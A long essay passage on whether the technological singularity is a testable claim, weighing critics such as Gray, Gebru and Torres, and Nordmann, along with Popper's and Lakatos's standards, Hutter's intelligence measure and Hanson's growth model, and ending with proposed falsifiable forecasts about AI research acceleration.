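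In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the British philosopher John Gray compared Kurzweil to Victorian scientists who looked for proof of life after death in seances, and to Bolshevik thinkers who hoped that science would abolish death. In Gray's view, the singularity resembles end-times myths in which a single event interrupts history and transforms the world. He had traced modern political utopias to such myths in *Black Mass* (2007).

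Gray's category is broad enough to include seances, revolutions and charts of computer prices, so the resemblance between them is easy to find but limited in what it can explain. His history is most useful as a warning that intelligent people have often mistaken the hope of escaping death for a scientific result.

Some insiders use religious language too. Clark wrote in *Import AI 410* that many people go into AI policy for "fundamentally eschatological reasons", meaning that they think powerful AI could end the world. This is his impression of his colleagues, not a survey. In the apocalypses that Geraci studied, the end is already certain, but the people Clark describes think AI could end the world if people design or manage it badly, and they go into policy to prevent that.

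### Gebru and Torres on the movement's ancestry

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement, criticize it on political grounds. The acronym covers seven overlapping sets of ideas: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace them to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which also hoped to improve humanity by producing better minds. They argue that these ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that those in it use promises of utopia to excuse the harm they do now.

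Eli Sennesh and James Hughes answered an earlier version of the argument in 2023, calling it a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles and leaves out the many transhumanists on the political left. Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024, also objected to treating the seven as one movement and accused Torres of taking philosophers' thought experiments out of context.

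The groups do overlap, as the careers of Yudkowsky and Bostrom show, but that doesn't establish that they share an aim. Some people in these groups build AI as fast as they can, while others, including Yudkowsky, want to stop it. Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on the groups' ancestry. They argue that engineers can test a system for safety only if they know what it is for, and a machine that is supposed to do everything has no defined range of uses to test. Someone could accept or reject this argument regardless of how likely they think a singularity is.

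### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

If people would believe in the singularity whether or not the evidence supported it, their belief isn't evidence for it. Religious hopes, commercial motives and shared friends are good reasons to give less weight to the declarations of 2025 and 2026. But they have no bearing on the returns to research or the price of computing, which other people can measure.

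The wish for comfort doesn't explain the whole movement. Good and Yudkowsky both hoped for a superintelligent machine at first and later came to fear it, but neither stopped expecting it. Doubters can have motives too. Turing suggested in 1950 that some people denied machines could think because they thought the consequences would be too dreadful.

An idea with an apocalyptic origin can turn out to be partly true, as happened with the atomic bomb. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells described atomic bombs that destroy the world's great cities, after which the survivors set up a world government and live in peace. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. The peaceful world government never came, but the bombs proved possible, even though a sceptic could have correctly pointed out that the story followed the pattern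 of an ancient apocalypse.

Nobody could have told the true part from the false part by studying Wells's motives. In 1939 Szilard and others measured how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits and found about two. A chain reaction needs more than one, so the result made the bomb a serious possibility.

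## Whether the singularity is a testable claim or an interpretation

Szilard could test one part of Wells's story because he knew what to count. Critics of the singularity say that its believers have nothing comparable to count. They make four complaints: there is no agreement on which variable the word refers to, intelligence isn't a single quantity that could explode, believers can always change the date or the definition, and nobody could identify the event until long afterwards. These complaints come from different people, and one can apply to a version of the singularity even if the others don't.

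### Too many variables

In *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, Grady Booch, a software engineer and IBM Fellow, told Marcus that the term "singularity" is "sufficiently imprecise", and so loaded with hopes and fears, that people struggle to discuss it rationally. He thought it was often most useful for selling books. Booch said the same of "AGI", but he still forecast that AGI was a few generations away. Marcus, who expected AGI within the century, defined it as intelligence that is flexible and general, and about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. This definition provides no unit of measurement, but people could at least argue about whether a particular machine meets it.

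Sandberg's survey is the best reply to Booch. It shows that several versions of the singularity do have variables. The table lists five models from the survey.

| Model | What it tracks | Turning point | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| LePoire | how complete each subfield of physics is | 1925 | progress begins to slow |
| Kapitza | world population | 2000 | growth begins to slow |
| Aunger | flow of energy through systems, and gaps between major transitions | about 2010 | a transition of 20 to 25 years, but no singularity |
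| Nottale and colleagues | dates of Western economic crises | about 2080 | the gaps between crises shrink to nothing |
| Hanson | world output | this century | a new and much faster mode of growth |

Booch is right that the word "singularity" is imprecise, but the reason is that it can refer to too many variables, each with its own possible turning point. For example, physics may have passed its turning point in 1925, while the world economy has not yet reached one.

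A model can also have a clear variable and an unclear starting point. In Solomonoff's model, the variable is the combined research capacity of computer scientists and their machines. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys initially doubles every four years, and each year's budget at first adds 1% to that capacity. Sandberg puts the point where capacity becomes infinite about 21 and a half years away. If the budget at first adds 10%, that point is about 11 years away, and if it adds 100%, less than five. But these years are counted from when machines come close to human ability at research, and somebody would have to decide when that had happened.

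Some defenders have responded to the confusion by claiming less. Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the Singularity Institute, opened a defence of the intelligence explosion by listing what he would not assume, including the continuation of Moore's law, exponential trends in technology, and the idea that faster computers necessarily think faster. This makes his claim much clearer but also harder to test, because some of the assumptions he left out could be checked against data.

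In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008), a philosopher at Darmstadt, raised a more serious objection, that enthusiasts measure one thing and draw conclusions about another. He described a chart of productivity since the dawn of humanity that rises gently until about 1750 and then steeply. Believers take it as proof that technology is accelerating. Nordmann attributed the rise to capitalism, since new markets and a finer division of labour can increase output without any new technology.

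His own evidence has the same weakness. He compared his life with his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. He thought the inventions of his own lifetime had changed little by comparison. One reader joked that the article's timeline had a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer.

Nordmann gave one number, an 80% fall in child mortality in industrialized countries during his grandmother's life. But mortality can't fall below zero, so progress will seem to slow even if medicine keeps improving at the same pace. If child mortality fell by 80% in each of two lifetimes, from 200 deaths per thousand to 40 and then to 8, the first fall would save 160 children per thousand and the second would save 32.

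One of Nordmann's examples has since been tested. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain–machine interface, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts predicted that by 2020 this would be as fast as speech. Nordmann objected that they had ignored how hard users must concentrate to send each bit. In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a paralysed man had typed 90 characters a minute by imagining that he was writing by hand. In 2023 they reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had reached 62 words a minute by trying to talk, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. The interfaces did not match speech by 2020, but the need to concentrate limited them less than Nordmann expected.

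People could check that forecast by measuring bits per minute, but this couldn't have tested the larger hope behind the forecast, direct communication between minds. Similarly, adding up the world's computer hardware in 2045 would test Kurzweil's total for that year without showing whether the hardware had brought the transformation he expects.

### Can intelligence explode if it isn't one quantity?

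In *AI and the Singularity*, a collection that reprints their 2017 essay on the limits of AI, Logan and Braga (2020) argue that machines will never be more intelligent than people. In their view, human intelligence includes curiosity, imagination, emotion, purpose, wisdom and humour as well as logic, while a computer has only logic, so the two cannot be meaningfully compared. They admit that they chose the traits subjectively. They wrote the essay because they feared that believers in the singularity would persuade people to lower the standard for intelligence until machines met it.

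Logan and Braga argue that machine and human intelligence can't be compared, and also that machines will always have less. If the first claim is true, nobody can establish the second. Their main example is also weak. In 2017, automated software at the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors missed a signal from two merging neutron stars because of a glitch at one site, and the scientist Reed Essick found it by checking the data himself. Logan and Braga conclude that AI alone will never entirely replace human intelligence, but one program's mistake can't show what every future program will be unable to do.

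Marcus makes the point about comparison more modestly. Like Riemer and Peter, he thinks machines have advanced much further along some dimensions of intelligence than along others, so no single number measures how intelligent a machine is. Good's definition doesn't need one, because a machine that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity is more intelligent however one weighs the activities. But his claim that intelligence would explode does require a number, because it is a claim about how much intelligence grows.

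The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took up this problem in "Can Intelligence Explode?" (2012). He and Shane Legg had earlier proposed measuring intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight and simple environments count most.

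This gives every agent a single score, but the score has a maximum, because no agent can do better than the best possible result in every environment, just as nobody can improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses. Intelligence measured this way could rise steeply, but not to infinity.

Hutter also distinguished intelligence from speed. In his thought experiment, a society of simulated minds runs on faster and faster computers. They would notice nothing odd about one another, because they would all speed up together, but the outside world would seem to slow down. People outside would see activity too fast to follow. The number of steps per second would explode, but no mind would get better at solving problems in the same number of steps.

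The formula is also hard to apply because nobody can calculate K exactly for every environment, though Legg and Joel Veness published a workable approximation in 2011. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure the programs, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this choice can push an agent's score close to the top or the bottom of the scale. They called the measure "entirely subjective", and Logan and Braga made much the same admission about their list.

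Thorstad mentions another candidate, François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Researchers can test this efficiency with Chollet's collection of visual puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has verified scores of about 98% on the first version. Those scores can't rise much further, so the test's designers have written harder versions. Scores on successive versions don't form a continuous scale that could show an intelligence explosion.

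A better reply to the critics, which also answers Riemer and Peter, is that Good's feedback loop needs only skill at designing machines, not general intelligence. This skill is easier to measure, for example by how much less computing a new design needs to do the same task. The returns to research, r, already describe the loop in these terms.

This reply makes it harder for defenders to argue that the consequences would be large. Thorstad asks why anyone should attribute enormous powers to a machine just because its intelligence is several orders of magnitude above ours. That is harder to answer if the machine is outstanding only at designing AI, since it might improve its successors very quickly without being much use at diplomacy or running a factory. Until someone supplies a better scale, critics are therefore right to reject "intelligence" as the quantity that grows explosively, but their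 objection doesn't rule out a loop in which AI systems design better AI systems.

### What would refute it?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He thought Marx's theory had originally met this standard because it predicted how revolutions would come about. When the predictions failed, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree, which saved the theory but made it impossible to refute.

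Believers in the singularity have changed their dates less than their critics suggest. Kurzweil still gives 2029 and 2045, Vinge's window still closes in 2030, and von Foerster's date for doomsday passed without being revised. The definitions have changed more. Vinge went from "completely unknowable" to "less understandable", and Hassabis identifies the singularity with the present era, a claim that nothing could refute.

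The claim "A machine will one day set off an intelligence explosion" gives no date, so although it could turn out to be true, waiting can never show that it is false, because the explosion might still come later. Popper put such statements outside science but didn't think them worthless. The idea that matter consists of atoms was untestable for most of its history, yet it guided people to theories they could test.

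Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) distinguishes laws of nature, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that produce them. His example of a trend was population growth, which he said might persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Von Foerster published his equation in 1960, and the population growth rate peaked within about three years. Popper's objection also applies to Kurzweil, whose "law" of accelerating returns is a trend in this sense. To forecast from it, Kurzweil has to argue that its causes will continue, and charting the trend over a longer period doesn't show that they will.

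The opposite view can be just as hard to refute. Sandberg found that economists usually chose equations that ruled out explosive growth from the start. In one paper, Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen applied the growth equation from the first section to knowledge. They called a history of knowledge plausible only if knowledge neither starts from zero nor becomes infinite at a finite date. A positive exponent e makes knowledge infinite at a finite date and a negative one makes it start from zero, so these conditions leave only exponential growth, without any use of data. Sandberg objects that the equation needn't hold forever to be useful. He also warns that people who already expect a singularity are more likely to fit curves that contain one.

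In principle, a single computer that matched human intelligence would refute Logan and Braga's claim that no computer ever can. But to make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance how a machine could demonstrate imagination or wisdom. Otherwise they could raise the standard whenever a machine came close, just as they fear believers will lower it.

Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, thought that scientists rarely abandon a theory over one failed prediction and are often right not to. They keep a "hard core" of central claims and adjust the assumptions around it. He therefore judged a whole research programme by its adjustments. A programme is progressive if they lead to surprising predictions, some of which come true. For example, Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, and it came back in 1758. A programme is degenerating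 if its supporters only explain away what has already happened.

By this standard Kurzweil's programme has a mixed record. He kept his law and both dates even when computing prices fell more slowly than the law implied and neural networks succeeded where he had expected brain scans to, which is the kind of repair Lakatos distrusted. But few experts in 1999 thought that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If one does so under the strict rules of his bet, his prediction will have been both surprising and correct.

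Good's programme looks stronger than it did ten years ago. Good and Vinge predicted that machines would take over some of the work of designing machines, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has started. However, someone who expects each generation of machines to bring smaller gains than the last would have predicted the same thing.

In "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued that belief in the singularity is fideistic, meaning that it rests on faith rather than on reason or evidence. They looked for a rational proof or an empirical case that would justify the belief and found neither. They compared the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, since both are weighty, unseen and distant in time. They added that the lack of justification doesn't mean the singularity won't happen.

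Some believers fit the description. Logan and Braga cite Anthony Levandowski, an engineer of self-driving cars who founded a religious organization to bring about a godhead based on AI. But the next ice age is also weighty, unseen and distant, and people have good evidence for expecting it. Whether belief in the singularity is a matter of faith therefore depends on how good the evidence for it is. Anyone who was certain in 2012 that an intelligence explosion would happen had gone well beyond the evidence, but someone who thought there was a 10% chance, and would have changed that figure as results came in, wasn't relying on faith. The three philosophers also wrote before anyone could measure AI speeding up AI research.

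### Naming a revolution afterwards

Marcus doubts that there will be "a single magic singularity moment". He expects machines to gradually become more reliable and general, with no day on which everyone agrees that AGI has arrived. If he is right, historians may date the singularity to the 2020s even though nobody at the time could have established whether it was happening.

Something similar happened with the Industrial Revolution. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines went into commercial use, and expected growth to stop eventually. The economic historian Arnold Toynbee popularized the term "Industrial Revolution" in English with lectures published in 1884, more than a century after the changes had begun.

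The term "Industrial Revolution" is an interpretation, because nobody can measure a revolution directly, but historians use measurements to argue about it. David Landes reported that Britain imported about 2.5 million pounds of raw cotton in 1760, 22 million in 1787 and 366 million in 1837, so imports doubled about every eleven years on average. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that British output grew by about 3% a year between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts lowered this estimate to about 2% in 1985.

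The lower figures for growth in the economy as a whole supported sceptics such as Rondo Cameron, who had already called the term a misnomer. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied in 1992 that national averages hide how radically some industries and regions changed. Both sides could say which figures helped their case and which didn't, but no figure could settle whether to use the term.

A term that people apply only in retrospect can still be open to evidence. "Singularity" could become such a term if its users named the data series they expect historians to consult, but most of those who declared in 2025 and 2026 that it had begun did not. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution also has a limit, because its historians could wait a century, while people who fear that machines will escape human control want to know in time to act.

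The need for hindsight also depends on how large the change is. Hanson treats the arrival of industry as the latest of several past singularities. In his model of successive exponentials, output doubles every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. If growth sped up again by as much as it did in either of those two transitions, world output would double every nine to sixteen days, and people would notice the change as it happened. According to Sandberg, each past transition took less time than one doubling had taken in the era before, so the next would be over within about six years.

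That forecast is clear, but it depends on a shaky estimate. In the fitted model, the industrial economy approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of almost 12% a year, which is more than twice as fast as the world economy has grown in any decade so far.

A steady change can also look sudden. Sandberg describes an idea of Yudkowsky's in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate, but people see little difference between one unintelligent machine and another. Suppose machines start at 0 and gain 5 points a year, and nearly all people score between 95 and 105. The machines seem stupid for 19 years, then pass through the whole human range in two years. An observer might report an explosion even though the rate never changed. With hindsight the observer could correct the mistake, but only if someone had kept the earlier scores.

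Marcus suggests a landmark that people might recognize at the time: the day when machines can learn enough on their own that they no longer need us to teach them. The landmark needs a more exact definition, but an observer could know in advance to look for it. The complaint about hindsight is therefore fair for gradual versions of the singularity whose supporters don't specify a data series to track, but not for Hanson's.

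### Five versions against the four requirements

A measurable claim needs a variable, a procedure for measuring it, a threshold, and an outcome that would count against the claim if it occurred by some date. The table applies these four criteria to five versions of the singularity.

| Version | Variable | Procedure | Threshold | Can fail by a date | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam's sentence | no | no | no | no | a quantity and a date |
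| Good's explosion | in part | no | in part | only for the first machine | a unit for design skill, and a rule for how much growth counts |
| Vinge's horizon | no | no | no | dates, but no test | forecasts that someone scores every year |
| Kurzweil's 2045 | yes, for hardware | in part | yes, for hardware | yes, for hardware | a measure of the transformation itself |
| A threshold on research acceleration | yes | in part | yes | no | outside measurement and a deadline |

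Ulam's remark fails every test, but it would be unfair to blame him for that, because he was recalling a conversation. Anyone who added a quantity and a date to the remark would be making their own claim.

Good supplied half of what he needed to make his claim testable. Skill at designing machines could be his variable, and his definition of an ultraintelligent machine gives a rough threshold, because one can compare a machine with the best people in each field. But that threshold marks only the start of the explosion. He gave no figure for the explosion itself, and the deadline he missed applied only to the first ultraintelligent machine.

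Forecasters could measure Vinge's horizon, the point beyond which he says events can't be predicted. Every year a panel could answer the same kinds of question about the next one, two, five and ten years, and someone could record how far ahead its answers still beat a simple rule such as "the recent trend will continue". If Vinge is right, that distance should shrink towards zero as superhuman machines take over research. Sandberg points out that experts are usually bad at long-range forecasting even without a singularity, so the panel would have to start well before then. Without earlier scores, nobody could tell a new horizon from ordinary ignorance. The horizon could be counted as reached in a year when the panel no longer beats the rule even twelve months ahead.

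Checking Kurzweil's hardware total in 2045 will require choosing a standard type of calculation, but the larger problem is that there is no test for the transformation the hardware is supposed to bring. He could supply one by naming effects in advance, such as a rate of economic growth or a level of life expectancy, and agreeing that the singularity hasn't happened if they are missing.

In the 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic came close to an operational definition of research acceleration. It used effective training compute, which combines the amount of computing used to train a model with the efficiency of the algorithms. The company estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and set the threshold at two years of such progress in one year, or roughly a thousandfold increase. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast doesn't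 by itself show that Anthropic has crossed this threshold, because METR used test scores and a different base period.

The definition has two gaps. Anthropic does the measuring, partly from data that outsiders can't see, and may count growth that it has only projected. The definition also has no deadline, because Anthropic meant it as an alarm and not as a forecast, so a failure to meet it wouldn't refute anything.

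A forecast built on the same idea could meet all four requirements. For example, someone could predict that before 2031 an AI system will do the research for a team whose staff and computers stay fixed, and that an outside evaluator will see the computing needed to reach a set test score halve five times, with each halving taking less time than the last. If no team has done this by the deadline, the forecast is wrong. Requiring five halvings is better than requiring three because, if the times differed only by luck, three would come out in descending order one time in six, but five would do so only one time in 120. Even a success wouldn't show that a sixth halving would be faster still. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues assume, five halvings take a little over three years, so a team that started in 2027 could finish in time.
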